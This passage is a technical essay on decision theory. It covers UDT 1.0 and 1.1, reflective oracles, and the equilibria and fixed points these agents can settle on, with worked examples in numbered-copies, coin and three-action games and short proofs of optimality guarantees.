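The proof matches the conditions for a Nash equilibrium with those for a reflective oracle. An agent's probability of taking a₁ is, by construction, the oracle's probability of answering 1 to the agent's query. In a Nash equilibrium, this probability must be 1 if a₁ does better against the others and 0 if it does worse, and it can be anything if the actions tie. A reflective oracle must meet the same requirements at the threshold ½.

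The converse also holds. For any equilibrium of a game, good or bad, we can fix the oracle's answers to the agents' queries to match it, and the extension theorem in the previous section then gives a full reflective oracle with those answers. So the agents will always play some equilibrium, but the choice of oracle determines which one.

Learning does not obviously help. Wyeth and colleagues study agents that initially don't know their environment and use Thompson sampling, acting on a hypothesis drawn at random according to their current beliefs. These agents converge to ε-Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy, but this guarantee also does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

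### Three consistent beliefs in the numbered-copies game

The theorem concerns separate agents, but it also covers a single agent that chooses independently at different observations. Each observation counts as a player with the agent's utility function.

In the numbered-copies game, let p be the probability that number 1 plays A, and q the probability that number 2 plays A. Count each copy's $10 prize as a utility of 1. For number 1, A wins with probability 1 − q and B wins with probability q. If the answer 1 stands for A, its comparison program returns 1 with probability

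(1 − q − q + 1)/2 = 1 − q.

Number 1 therefore plays A if q is below ½ and B if q is above ½, and at q = ½ it can play either. The same rule holds for number 2, with p in place of q. If q is below ½, then p must be 1, which in turn forces q to be 0. If q is above ½, then p must be 0 and q must be 1. If q is exactly ½, number 2 must be indifferent, so p is ½ as well. That leaves three fixed points:

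| Probability of A at 1 | Probability of A at 2 | Expected winnings of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10 |
| 0 | 1 | $10 |
| ½ | ½ | $5 |

In the last row, the agent's beliefs are all correct. It believes that it plays A half the time at each number, and it does. Given that belief, A and B are each worth $5, so neither copy passes up a better action. Yet the agent earns half of what UDT 1.1 would earn.

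The reason is that the improvement requires changing p and q together. Each copy's expected winnings are $10 × [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]. When p and q are both ½, changing either one alone leaves this at $5. Raising p by d and lowering q by d gives $5 + $20d², which reaches $10 when d is ½. A procedure that considers one observation at a time, holding the other choice fixed, cannot find this gain.

The 50/50 fixed point is fragile. If number 1 leans even slightly towards A, number 2 does best to play B for certain, which makes A the better choice at number 1. But other games have bad fixed points that survive small disturbances. The earlier coin game offers the agent $10 or $20 and pays nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. With independent choices, the agent can consistently believe that it takes $20 on both sides, that it takes $10 on both sides, or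 that it takes $20 with probability ⅓ on each side. These beliefs earn it $20, $10 and about $6.67. The belief that it takes $10 survives small disturbances because the agent switches to $20 only if it thinks the probability of taking $20 on the other side is above ⅓.

### The best policy is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium may not be the best policy

A policy with the highest prior value is always among the fixed points. Suppose an agent follows such a policy and considers changing its action at only one observation. If the change raised its expected utility, the changed policy would have a higher prior value than the best policy, which is impossible.

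In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, cousin_it states this in terms of games. If the players share a utility function, they are in equilibrium when they all use UDT, and no other way of playing has a higher expected utility. He concludes that a player can use UDT without assuming that the others do. The argument excludes the prisoner's dilemma because its players value the same outcome differently. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

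One reader replied that the argument at most justifies assuming that the other players use UDT. If they have settled on something else, playing one's part in the best policy may be a mistake. cousin_it accepted the correction and said he kept changing his mind about the idea. Another reader pointed out that unilateral decisions based on an equilibrium can lead to a poor equilibrium. Both objections hold in the coin game, where an agent that chooses $20 on one side gets nothing if it chooses $10 on the other.

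The same one-way relation holds when an observation can occur more than once. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) shows this for an agent that remembers nothing. The agent's action depends only on what it currently observes, and different states of the world may look the same to it. CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption, which here weights each state by the expected number of times the agent will be in it. Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if every action it ever takes at an observation has the highest expected utility under these weights, with the rest of the policy's behaviour held fixed.

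Taylor's proof shifts a small amount of probability at one observation from an action a to an action b. The resulting change in prior value is proportional to the weighted expected utility of b minus that of a. If b is better, the shift improves the policy, so the original policy was not optimal. Every optimal policy is therefore locally optimal. Taylor notes that some locally optimal policies are not optimal, just as some equilibria of cooperative games are not.

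Wei Dai gave an example of this failure in a comment on Abram Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). A driver comes to a first exit and, if they continue, a second that looks identical. At each exit, the driver cannot remember whether there was an earlier one. Taking the first exit is worth 1, taking the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the driver should always continue. But suppose the driver is certain that they always exit. Then this must be the first exit, and if they continued, they would take the second and get 0. Exiting now is worth 1, so the driver exits.

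The third locally optimal policy is also the worst policy. A driver who continues with probability c at each exit has a prior value of 1 − c + 2c², which is lowest at c = ¼, where it is 0.875. Under that policy, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability ¼. Weighted by these probabilities, exiting is worth 1 × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 1 and continuing is worth 1 × ½ + ¼ × 2 = 1. The two actions tie, so the driver has no reason to deviate from the policy.

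Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far the positive half of this relation extends. They model a predictor, or a twin who thinks like the agent, as running simulations of the agent. For example, a predictor that is right 75% of the time could simulate the agent half the time and otherwise guess at random. The agent must then allow for the possibility that it is a simulation. They call a policy ratifiable if causal decision theory endorses it on the assumption that the agent follows it. When the other party's behaviour depends on the agent's policy in a suitably smooth way, the policies with the highest prior value are all ratifiable. Their main results cover a single observation, and they show that the approach can fail when the dependence is discontinuous.

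Ratifiable policies can still be bad, as one of the paper's examples shows. Dorothea plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea thinks that Theodora's probability of cooperating each time rises from ⅙ if Dorothea never cooperates to ⅚ if she always does. Three policies are ratifiable: never cooperating, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. Under the paper's payoffs, their prior values are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, respectively. The 0.88 policy is the best available to Dorothea, and the 0.36 policy is the worst.

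UDT 1.0 does not make the absent-minded driver's mistake. The driver observes the same thing at both exits, so when UDT 1.0 conditions on its policy being to continue at one, its choice changes at both. Demski first equated UDT 1.0 with causal decision theory under the self-indication assumption, but corrected the post after Dai objected. Dai added that UDT 1.0 can probably coordinate some choices at different observations, but that others seem to need UDT 1.1. The numbered-copies game with independent choices is one that seems to need it.

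### Actions of probability zero

In the examples so far, the agent's estimate for each action was correct, given what it would do elsewhere. Consistency does not guarantee even a correct estimate for an action that the agent is certain it will not take.

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it is certain that it will take the $5. The expected utility of taking the $10 is an average over the cases in which it takes the $10. Those cases have total probability zero, so the average is zero divided by zero, and the rules of probability allow any value. If the agent's estimate happens to be $0, it takes the $5. Its belief about its behaviour is then correct, and nothing it observes contradicts its estimate for the $10.

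A reader commenting on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) asked why this is a problem, since people easily choose the $10. Demski replied that someone who knows they will take the $10 might also have absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it. These beliefs do no harm because the person takes the better bill anyway. An agent that knows it will take the $5 can have equally absurd beliefs about taking the $10. Demski thought it hard for a person to get into this second situation, but not so hard for a formal reasoner that treats itself as part of the world.

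Only estimates that are too low can persist in this way. If the agent expected another action to yield more than the one it believes it will take, it would take that other action, and its belief about its own behaviour would be false.

The causal comparison program avoids the problem because it puts "take the $10" into the world model and reads off the result. But it needs a world model in which someone has already marked where the agent's action enters. UDT 1.0 only conditions on its own policy, so it is vulnerable to the problem whenever its prior is certain about what that policy does.

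Giving the agent a small doubt about its own choice seems to be an easy fix. If it gives taking the $10 any positive probability, it can estimate the payoff from the cases in which it takes the $10. It gets $10 in all of them, so its estimate is right and it takes the $10. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses this idea to build a decision procedure. Its oracle answers questions about conditional probabilities, and the construction accepts only oracles that are limits of slightly inaccurate ones under which every possible set of answers has positive probability. At each step towards the limit, both bills have positive probability and the comparison favours the $10. The limit therefore favours it too, and the agent takes the $10 with certainty. Game theorists use a similar device, trembling-hand perfection, to keep only equilibria that survive small mistakes.

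The post's author later found that the method can fail when an agent decides in stages. In the counterexample, a first part of the agent either ends the game with utility 0 or passes control to a second part, which chooses between utilities of ½ and 1. In one stable equilibrium, the second part always takes ½ because it believes that if it chose 1, the first part would have ended the game. The first part never ends the game in this equilibrium. With slightly inaccurate oracles, however, it has a tiny probability of doing so, which can be higher when the second part chooses 1, and this correlation remains in the limit. The author considered this a serious problem for games in which several players share a payoff, such as the numbered-copies game.

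Garrabrant raised a further difficulty in the same discussion as Demski. If an agent thinks it might take the $10 but never would, its doubt is unjustified. To make the doubt accurate, it must sometimes take actions that look bad, and some of these, such as switching itself off, are irreversible. He also described a version in which the agent has a twin with the same source code and the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. A small independent doubt no longer helps. If each takes the $10 with probability ε, the $10 is worth $10 × ε and the $5 is worth $5 × (1 − ε), so the $5 is better whenever ε is below ⅓. The doubt gives the agent a correct estimate of what would happen if it alone changed its choice, but it gains only if both change.

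One could also program the agent to take any action that it finds to have probability exactly zero, which would make the finding false. This fails with a reflective oracle because no finite number of queries can distinguish zero from a very small probability. If some query could, the agent would have no consistent probability of taking the action. If the probability were zero, the agent would be certain to take the action, and if it were anything else, the rule would not apply.

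### Selecting a better fixed point

Since some fixed points are good and others are bad, several researchers have tried to add a rule for choosing among them. Garrabrant's *Cooperative oracles introduction*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, builds this rule into the oracle. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that is roughly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other reflective oracle would make one of the programs better off without making another worse off. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with the same probability as the other, any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent. A cooperative oracle selects 1, so both cooperate.

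Ordinary Pareto optimality would not work, because for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite utility function. Any change that helps the first hurts the second, so every oracle would count as optimal. Garrabrant therefore considers only the programs on which a computation depends. One program depends on another if it queries the oracle about that program, directly or through a chain of other programs. A third party who wants the two prisoners to defect then has no influence, since neither prisoner depends on it. Garrabrant calls this notion of dependence clunky and expects a better one to lead to a better definition.

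When all the players share a utility function, the Pareto-optimal fixed points are the ones with the highest value. The best policy is always a fixed point, so agents that maximise expected utility with a cooperative oracle would do as well as UDT 1.1. In the numbered-copies game, such an oracle would have to choose AB or BA rather than 50/50. In the coin game, it would have to choose $20 on both sides.

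The mathematical support for the general theory has a gap. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* reports a proof that cooperative oracles exist, but the theorem that links them to particular outcomes of a game requires each player's strategy to vary continuously with the others' behaviour. A utility-maximising player's strategy does not, because it jumps from one action to the other at a tie.

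The post also gives a counterexample to removing the requirement by letting the choice of oracle determine the player's possible responses at a tie. One player flips a fair coin, and the other chooses among three moves by querying the oracle about the coin. If the oracle answers 1 half the time, the three moves have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. If it always answers 1, the first move is certain. An even mixture of these two responses would give 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%, but no oracle produces it. The set of possible responses is therefore not convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply. This does not affect the two-action games above, because each agent makes only one query and the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues supplies an oracle for every equilibrium.

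A cooperative oracle also cannot create an equilibrium that the agents' programs do not allow. *Reflective oracles and superationality* asked whether agents with reflective oracles could do better than Nash equilibria. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma maximise their own utility while holding the other's behaviour fixed, the only fixed point is mutual defection, so the oracle has no other equilibrium to select. In the discussion of that post, cousin_it objected that an oracle that pulls players towards better outcomes is a solution imposed from above. The objection has some force for UDT 1.0 as well, because the search for the best policy has moved from the agent into the definition of its oracle. *Distributed Cooperation* answers part of the objection with a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of a game, the kind a cooperative oracle would select.

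Demski's *FixDT* (2023) lets the agent choose among consistent beliefs. The name is Garrabrant's and stands for fixed-point decision theory. The agent starts with a function f, which takes any set of probabilities it might adopt and returns the probabilities that would then be correct. It must adopt probabilities p for which f(p) = p, and among these it must choose the ones with the highest expected utility. In the coin game, f has the three fixed points found above if f is accurate and the agent acts on its expectations. FixDT selects the one in which the agent takes $20 on both sides, which is the policy UDT 1.1 would choose.

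Demski doubts that an agent could learn f from experience. In a simplified version of his argument, a motor runs with whatever probability the agent assigns to it running, so f(p) = p and every probability is a fixed point. The agent gives equal weight to this true hypothesis and to a false one, under which the motor runs with probability p/2. Its combined estimate is ¾p, which equals p only when p is 0. The agent therefore expects the motor not to run, and it doesn't. Both hypotheses gave this result probability 1, so the agent has no reason to lower its weight on the false one, and it never learns that it could have started the motor. As in the $5 and $10 problem, the agent never tests its beliefs about the option it rejects.

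Experience favours some fixed points over others. A fixed point is attractive if beliefs near it produce results even nearer to it, and repulsive if they produce results further away. Demski argues informally that agents can learn attractive points but not repulsive ones, and that the attractive ones may be terrible. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank failures help to cause them, so that about 5% more banks fail than it forecasts. Each honest correction raises the next forecast and causes more failures. The network could forecast 10% fewer failures than it expects, but its forecasts would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers could learn to adjust them back up.

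A later review of the post found nothing wrong with restricting the agent to attractive points, and sketched how learning might then work. An agent watches two systems without knowing which is which. One responds to the agent's beliefs, and the other behaves like a fair coin. If the responsive system exaggerates whatever the agent believes, that system's outputs soon stop looking like coin flips, and the agent can learn which system it controls. But an attractive fixed point can still be bad. In the coin game, taking $10 on both sides is attractive from any nearby belief, just as taking $20 is.

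The self-belief condition also selects a fixed point, but through an assumption about the agent's prior. The coin game has three consistent beliefs, which give the policy of taking $20 on both sides probability 1, 0 and ⅑. A consistent agent that gives this policy a probability above ⅑ must therefore be at the fixed point where the probability is 1, so it takes the $20.

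## When does believing that one follows the improved procedure make one's choices nearly optimal?

In the coin game, the agent took the $20 because its beliefs about itself were consistent and gave the best policy a high enough probability. The self-belief condition requires only something like the second. The agent's prior must give probability at least 1 − δ to its own policy being the one UDT 1.1 would choose, but this belief need not be true. The belief alone makes UDT 1.0 choose the best policy if that policy beats all others by a wide enough margin. But when two policies are almost equally good, an agent can be 98% sure that it follows the best one and still win nothing.

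There appears to be no published theorem about UDT 1.0 under this condition. Dai at first assumed that choosing the best action at each observation would produce the best policy, because UDT 1.0 accounts for logical correlations between its instances. He dropped this assumption when he found the numbered-copies game. UDT 1.01, a later attempt at a version that a computer could run, limits the games the agent may face and has it look for small improvements on what it expects itself to do. It aims for a policy that no small change would improve, which need not be the best policy. The closest published claim is a theorem in Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025). The theorem assumes that the agent trusts itself to keep using its own rule, not that the rule is optimal, and Wyeth has since marked it as broken.

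For finite games there is a short proof. The proof and the numerical examples that follow it are new, unpublished work and use only elementary probability.

### A guarantee for finite games

Suppose that there are finitely many observations and actions, so that a policy is a finite table with one action for each observation. The agent's prior gives every such table a probability of being its own policy. The proof needs four assumptions:

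- prior values lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy π* beats the next best by Δ, the optimality gap;
- the prior gives π* probability at least 1 − δ;
- at every observation, the prior gives every action a positive probability;
- if the agent learned exactly which policy it had, its expected utility would be the prior value V of that policy.

UDT 1.0 rates an action a at observation o by E[U | π(o) = a]. Under the last assumption, this is the average of V over the policies that take a at o, weighted by their probability given π(o) = a.

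Consider first the action that π* takes at o. If the agent learns that its policy takes this action, it can rule out some other policies but not π*. The probability of π* therefore stays the same or rises, so it is still at least 1 − δ. The remaining policies are worth at least 0, which gives

E[U | π(o) = π*(o)] ≥ (1 − δ)V(π*) ≥ V(π*) − δ.

Now take any other action a. Since π* does not take a at o, the average covers only policies other than π*, and each of these is worth at most V(π*) − Δ. Therefore

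E[U | π(o) = a] ≤ V(π*) − Δ.

If δ is less than Δ, the first estimate is higher than the second at every observation. UDT 1.0 then takes the action π*(o) at each o, so it follows the best policy exactly.

For payoffs in dollars, δ times the difference between the best and worst policies' payoffs must be less than the difference between the best and next best. In the coin game, the best policy is worth $20, the next best $10 and the other two nothing. The condition is then δ × $20 < $10, so the agent needs to give the best policy a probability above ½. It can divide the rest among the other three in any way.

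Just below ½, the division does matter. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.49 to taking $20 on both sides, 0.50 to taking $20 on heads and $10 on tails, and 0.01 to taking $10 on both sides. On heads, it expects $20 × 0.49/0.99, or about $9.90, from taking $20 and $10 from taking $10, so it takes $10. On tails, it expects $20 from taking $20 and about 20 cents from taking $10, so it takes $20. Its choices differ, so it gets nothing. If the first two probabilities were 0.51 and 0.48 instead, it would expect about $10.30 from taking $20 on heads, and it would take $20 on both sides.

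Some games that are very hard for UDT 1.1 are easy for an agent with this belief. For example, a game might pay 1 to an agent with one particular policy and 0 to any other agent. UDT 1.1 may have to search through every policy to find the right one. But Δ is 1, so UDT 1.0 succeeds if it gives the right policy any positive probability. Each action in that policy is then worth more than 0, while all other actions are worth 0.

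When only one observation calls for a decision, the agent does not need to believe that it follows the improved procedure. Each policy then consists of a single action, so E[U | π(o) = a] is the prior value of taking a. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that meets the other assumptions pays even if it is 99% sure that it will refuse. The agent's beliefs about its own policy matter only when the value of an action depends on what the agent does after other observations.

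### An agent that is 98% sure and wins nothing

In the numbered-copies game, AB and BA are equally good, so Δ is 0 and the guarantee does not apply. Suppose UDT 1.1 breaks the tie in favour of AB, and the agent is 98% sure that AB is its policy:

| Choice at 1 | Choice at 2 | Probability in the prior | Winnings of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.98 | $10 |
| B | A | 0.01 | $10 |
| A | A | 0.01 | $0 |
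| B | B | 0 | $0 |

The policies that take A at 1 are AB and AA, so A is worth $10 × 0.98/0.99, or about $9.90. The only policy with positive probability that takes B at 1 is BA, which always wins, so B is worth $10 and the agent plays B at 1.

Number 2 also compares A with B. AB is the only policy with positive probability that takes B at 2, so B is worth $10. The policies that take A at 2 are BA and AA, which are equally likely, so A is worth $5. So number 2 also plays B, and both copies get nothing.

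This happens because conditioning on a rare action can completely change the agent's beliefs about its other choices. Before number 1 considers an action, it is 98% sure that number 2 plays B. Given that it plays B itself, it is certain that number 2 plays A. The self-belief condition allows this because it limits the total probability of all policies other than AB to 2% but doesn't restrict how that 2% is distributed, and only those other policies play B at 1. If the agent had treated its choices as independent, it would have stayed 98% sure that number 2 plays B, and B at 1 would have been worth only 20 cents.

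Greater confidence in AB does not help. If BA and AA each have probability one in a million and AB has the rest, playing A at 1 is worth about a thousandth of a cent less than $10. Playing B there is worth exactly $10, so the agent still plays B at 1. For every positive δ, there is a prior of this kind under which the agent wins nothing. If the agent gives AB probability exactly 1, playing B at 1 has no defined value.

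The example also does not depend on the agent giving probability zero to BB, the policy it actually follows. Writing P(AB) for the prior probability of AB, and so on, a little algebra shows that number 1 prefers B when

P(BA) × P(AA) > P(AB) × P(BB).

With the probabilities in the table, the left side is 0.0001, so moving probability from AB to BB doesn't change number 1's choice as long as P(BB) stays below about 0.0001. Above that level, B at 1 becomes risky enough for number 1 to choose A. The outcome depends on the relative sizes of several very small probabilities, and being 98% sure of AB barely constrains them.

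The agent can also fail when AB is slightly better than BA rather than tied with it. Suppose AB still pays each copy $10 but BA pays each copy $9.81, so AB is the only best policy. Suppose also that the agent gives AB probability 0.98, AA 0.0199 and BA 0.0001. At number 1, A is worth about $9.80 and B is worth $9.81, so number 1 plays B for an expected gain of about one cent. At number 2, B is worth $10 and A is worth about 5 cents, so number 2 also plays B, and both copies get nothing.

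If BA paid $9.79 or less, this could not happen for any prior that gives AB 98%. The agent's doubt can lower its estimate for an action in AB by at most 2% of $10, or 20 cents, and the gap would be at least 21 cents. Since a gap of 21 cents is enough and one of 19 cents is not, the bound can hardly be improved without assuming more about the prior.

A similar difficulty came up in the discussion under *In memoryless cartesian environments*. The person who proposed an evidential rule for agents without memory granted that its coordination between different observations was "definitely not optimal", and saw no evidential way to do it well. The numbered-copies example suggests why. Both copies draw correct conclusions from the same prior, but each considers only what follows if the policy takes B at its own number, and not what follows if the policy takes B at both.

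### Actions taken from different good policies

Without a gap, the self-belief condition still guarantees that each action the agent takes, considered separately, belongs to some policy whose prior value is within δ of the best. The action that UDT 1.0 chooses at o has an estimate at least as high as the estimate for π*(o), which is at least V(π*) − δ. The chosen action's estimate is an average over policies that take that action, so at least one of them has a prior value at least as high as the estimate.

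But different actions can come from different policies. In the numbered-copies game, B at 1 comes from BA and B at 2 comes from AB. Both policies are optimal, but combining these two actions gives BB, which is one of the two worst policies.

This suggests a more general guarantee than the one that uses Δ. Here, a policy counts as good if its prior value is within δ of the best. A combined policy is one whose action at each observation matches that of some good policy, possibly a different one for each observation. If every combined policy has a prior value within ε of the best, UDT 1.0 loses at most ε, because its own policy is a combined policy. When δ is less than Δ, π* is the only good policy and therefore the only combined policy, so the loss is zero.

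The more general version covers many harmless ties. Suppose the agent in the coin game sometimes also has to name a colour, which has no effect on its winnings. Every policy that takes $20 on both sides is now optimal, whatever colour it names, so Δ is 0. But a combination of these policies also takes $20 on both sides, so an agent that is more than 50% sure of one of them still gets $20, even if it names a different colour from the one it expected.

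Small gaps are also common in games with many observations. If a choice matters only when its observation occurs, and that observation has probability 1/1,024, then changing only that choice changes the prior value by at most 1/1,024. The gap is no larger, so the simple guarantee requires the agent to be more than 99.9% sure of its policy. This is stricter than necessary when a mistake at one observation does little harm, although many such mistakes can add up to a large loss.

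### Believing in a policy and believing that one does what is best

The fourth assumption, that the agent's policy affects its expected utility only through V, can fail if the agent believes that it follows UDT 1.1 but does not know what UDT 1.1 would choose.

Suppose an agent must choose A or B but has not finished the long calculation that would show which is better. It gives probability 0.99 to the calculation showing that A is worth $10 and B nothing, and 0.01 to it showing that B is worth $100 and A nothing. On average, A is worth $9.90 and B $1. But the agent is sure that it will do whatever the finished calculation would favour. Given that it takes A, it concludes that A is better and expects $10. Given that it takes B, it concludes that B is better and expects $100, so UDT 1.0 takes B.

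This agent is 99% sure it will take A, the action with the higher prior value. There are only two policies, so the gap is as large as it can be, and the first three assumptions hold. The fourth fails because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the result of the calculation, so the expected utility given that its policy is B is $100, while the prior value of B is only $1.

The mistake would not arise if the agent's uncertainty about its policy were independent of its uncertainty about everything else. For the guarantee, being 99% sure that one follows a particular policy is safer than being sure only that one does whatever is best. The two beliefs are equivalent for an agent that already knows which policy is best, but such an agent has little need for UDT 1.0. The earlier objection to McAllister's function M applies here too, since someone who writes a prior that favours π*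 must first have found π*. The guarantee is useful only if the agent can acquire the belief with less work than finding π* takes.

The third assumption, that every action has positive probability, ensures that each conditional expectation is defined. The probabilities can be arbitrarily small, because the bound for actions outside π* does not depend on them. But in practice, an agent that almost never takes an action has little evidence about the action's consequences, so its estimate may be wrong.

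The guarantee survives any underestimate of an off-policy action, because an underestimate gives the agent even less reason to take that action, and the policy it believes it follows is already the best. An overestimate can break the guarantee only if it is large enough to close the gap. If off-policy estimates can be too high by at most η, the agent still follows π* as long as δ + η < Δ. Wyeth traces the fault in his own proof to underestimates of off-policy actions, which do more harm there because his assumption does not require the policy the agent expects to follow to be a good one.

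### When the belief is also true

The agent that was 98% sure of AB thought it played A at 1 with probability 0.99, but it always played B there. With a reflective oracle, it could have found this out.

Suppose number 1's program always stops and, acting on the prior in the table, plays B. A reflective oracle must then report that the probability of A is 0. The prior in the table puts it at 0.99, so that prior is not a fixed point. If the agent replaces its prior with the oracle's answers, its choices may change, and the oracle must also be right about the new choices.

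A reflective oracle also limits the correlations in the table, because its answers to separate calls are independent. If the agent knows its own program, and its choices at 1 and 2 depend only on separate calls, an accurate belief treats the two choices as independent. The numbered-copies game then has the three fixed points found earlier, where AB has probability 1, 0 or ¼. If an agent at one of these fixed points gives AB a probability above ¼, it must play AB for certain. Correlations can return if the agent is unsure which program it is, because its action at one observation is evidence about its program, and so about its other actions.

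If the belief is true, the agent is nearly optimal whatever its decision procedure and whatever the gap. An agent that follows π* with probability at least 1 − δ, and whose other policies are worth at least 0, has prior value at least (1 − δ)V(π*), which is no less than V(π*) − δ. This holds even if the agent acts at random with those probabilities. The gap bound is needed when the belief may be false, because it shows when UDT 1.0 will make the belief true by acting on it.

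However, the agent's belief about its own policy cannot be exactly true if the third assumption holds. If δ is less than Δ, the agent follows π* with certainty, but its small doubt about doing so is accurate only if it sometimes takes other actions. This is the difficulty that Garrabrant raised about the $5 and $10 bills.

Occasional mistakes make the doubt accurate, and the agent's belief remains consistent if they are rare and independent. Suppose there are n observations, and at each one the agent intends to follow π* but makes a mistake with probability η, with every action possible as a mistake. The probability that it makes no mistakes is at least 1 − nη. If nη is less than Δ, an agent that knows all this still finds π*(o) best at every observation, so it intends to follow π*, as it believes. In the coin game, an agent that knows it has a 1% chance of a mistake on each side takes $20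 on both sides with probability 0.9801, and its policy is worth about $19.60.

Correlated mistakes can destroy the fixed point when the gap is small. Suppose an agent in the numbered-copies game intends to play AB, but slips into BA or AA with probability 0.01 each. If it knew this, its prior would be the one in the table, and it would choose B at both numbers. So it cannot accurately believe that it intends to play AB. The counterexample to conditional oracles in the previous section has a similar cause, since it also involves a very rare action at one stage that is correlated with a choice at another.

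Random choices raise a further difficulty when a world runs the agent's program more than once at the same observation, as it does when a predictor simulates the agent. The proof treats a policy as a fixed table, so the predictor and the agent should always find the same action. With a reflective oracle, each run makes fresh calls and can give a different result. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 when two runs agree and 0 when they differ. An agent that chooses between two actions at random gets 1 if the choice is made once and reused, but averages only ½ if each run chooses separately. Storing the first result and reusing it fixes simple cases, but this is harder to do when the world program may make endless calls without producing an output. The difficulty does not arise when δ is less than Δ and the agent makes no mistakes, because the agent then has a strict preference at every observation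 and never chooses at random.

Experience can also correct some false beliefs. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study reinforcement learning agents, which learn the values of their actions from rewards, in environments that may respond to the agent's policy. They prove that such an agent can converge to a policy only if the policy is ratifiable, which here means that it takes only actions that are optimal given that policy. In the numbered-copies game, BB is not ratifiable, because each copy would win by switching to A while the other kept playing B. Such an agent therefore could not settle on BB.

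Taking $10 on both sides in the coin game passes the test, because the agent would get nothing if it switched on only one side. If it had a 1% chance of a mistake on each side, it would correctly value taking $10 at $9.90 and taking $20 at 20 cents. Its beliefs about itself would also be correct, but they would give the best policy a probability of only one in 10,000, so it would not satisfy the self-belief condition for any useful δ.

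## Why can small errors at single observations add up to a large loss?

The agent that was 98% sure of the best policy won nothing because its prior linked a rare action at one number to a particular action at the other. An agent that treats its choices as independent cannot fail for that reason. Each action it picks would lose little if it followed the best policy at every other observation. But it picks all its actions this way, and the resulting policy can still be worthless.

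### A bound for one action at a time

The bounds and the three-action game that follow are elementary and unpublished, like the earlier proof for finite games. Suppose the agent makes a choice at each of n observations, and believes that these choices are independent and that each matches π* with probability at least 1 − δ. Prior values again lie between 0 and 1.

Because the choices are independent, conditioning on π(o) = a doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the other n − 1 choices. Each of those differs from π*'s choice with probability at most δ, so the probability that at least one differs is at most (n − 1)δ.

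Let Vₒ(a) be the prior value of taking a at o and following π* everywhere else. The agent's estimate for a is an average that gives Vₒ(a) a weight of at least 1 − (n − 1)δ. The rest of the average lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate is within (n − 1)δ of Vₒ(a). At worst, the estimate for the chosen action is too high by this amount and the estimate for π*(o) is too low by the same amount. The chosen action has the highest estimate, so

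Vₒ(a) ≥ V(π*) − 2(n − 1)δ.

With two observations and δ = 0.02, each choice taken alone loses at most 0.04. With 1,024 observations, δ must be about one in 200,000 to keep the loss from each choice below 0.01.

### Two harmless choices that lose everything

Consider a game in which an agent chooses A, B or C at each of two observations. The payoffs are:

| | A at the other | B at the other | C at the other |
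|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Several policies are worth 1, and we can suppose UDT 1.1 breaks the tie in favour of AA. A UDT 1.0 agent expects to play A with probability 1 − δ and C with probability δ at each observation, independently. It values A at 1 − δ, because A gets 0 if the other choice is C. It values B at 1, because B gets 1 whether the other choice is A or C. It therefore plays B at both observations and gets 0.

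B's conditional expectation is defined only if B has positive probability. If the agent gives B a small probability η and reduces the probability of C to δ − η, A is worth 1 − δ + η and B is worth 1 − η. The agent still plays B as long as η is below δ/2.

The loss occurs only when the agent switches from A to B at both observations, because AB and BA are each worth as much as AA.

The example needs a third action. With only two actions, two observations and δ below ½, the agent could prefer B to A at both observations only if BB gave at least as much utility as AA. In the example, the agent plays B at each observation to guard against playing C at the other. It never plays C, and the precaution fails because it plays B at both.

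A large loss can still occur when one policy is best by a small margin. If AB and BA yield 0.99, and BC and CB yield 0.995, AA is the only best policy. But with δ = 0.02, A is worth 0.98 and B about 0.990, so the agent still plays BB. The earlier gap bound would apply only if AA were better than every other policy by about 0.04.

A true belief can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent intends to play A but slips into C 2% of the time, independently at each observation. If it knows this, B looks better in the original game, so it cannot consistently intend to play AA. When the gap is small, even independent mistakes can eliminate a good fixed point.

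### When the effects of choices add up

A game is additive if its prior value is a constant plus a separate contribution from the action at each observation. If the three-action game were additive, BB would be worth 1, since switching either choice alone from A to B has no effect. BB is actually worth 0, so the entire loss comes from the interaction between the two switches.

If each of the n chosen actions causes a loss of at most 2(n − 1)δ and these losses add up, the total loss is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 1,024 observations, δ must be no more than about five in a billion to keep this bound below 0.01.

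This bound is far too loose if the game is additive for every policy. The agent's actions elsewhere then add the same amount to every estimate at o, so UDT 1.0 finds the best action exactly. An agent with independent beliefs loses nothing, however wrong those beliefs are. The bound is more useful when losses add for the policy the agent actually plays, but not necessarily for the policies it wrongly expects to play. If the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by at most κ, the total loss is at most 2n(n − 1)δ + κ. In the three-action game, κ is 1.

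Correlated beliefs can mislead an agent even in an additive game. An unsigned draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, gives an example with two actions. The first yields 0.9 if the choice at another observation is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while the second yields 0.8 or 0.1 in the same cases. The first is better by 0.1 in either case. But if the agent believes that the first action is correlated with the bad choice and the second with the good one, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and takes the second.

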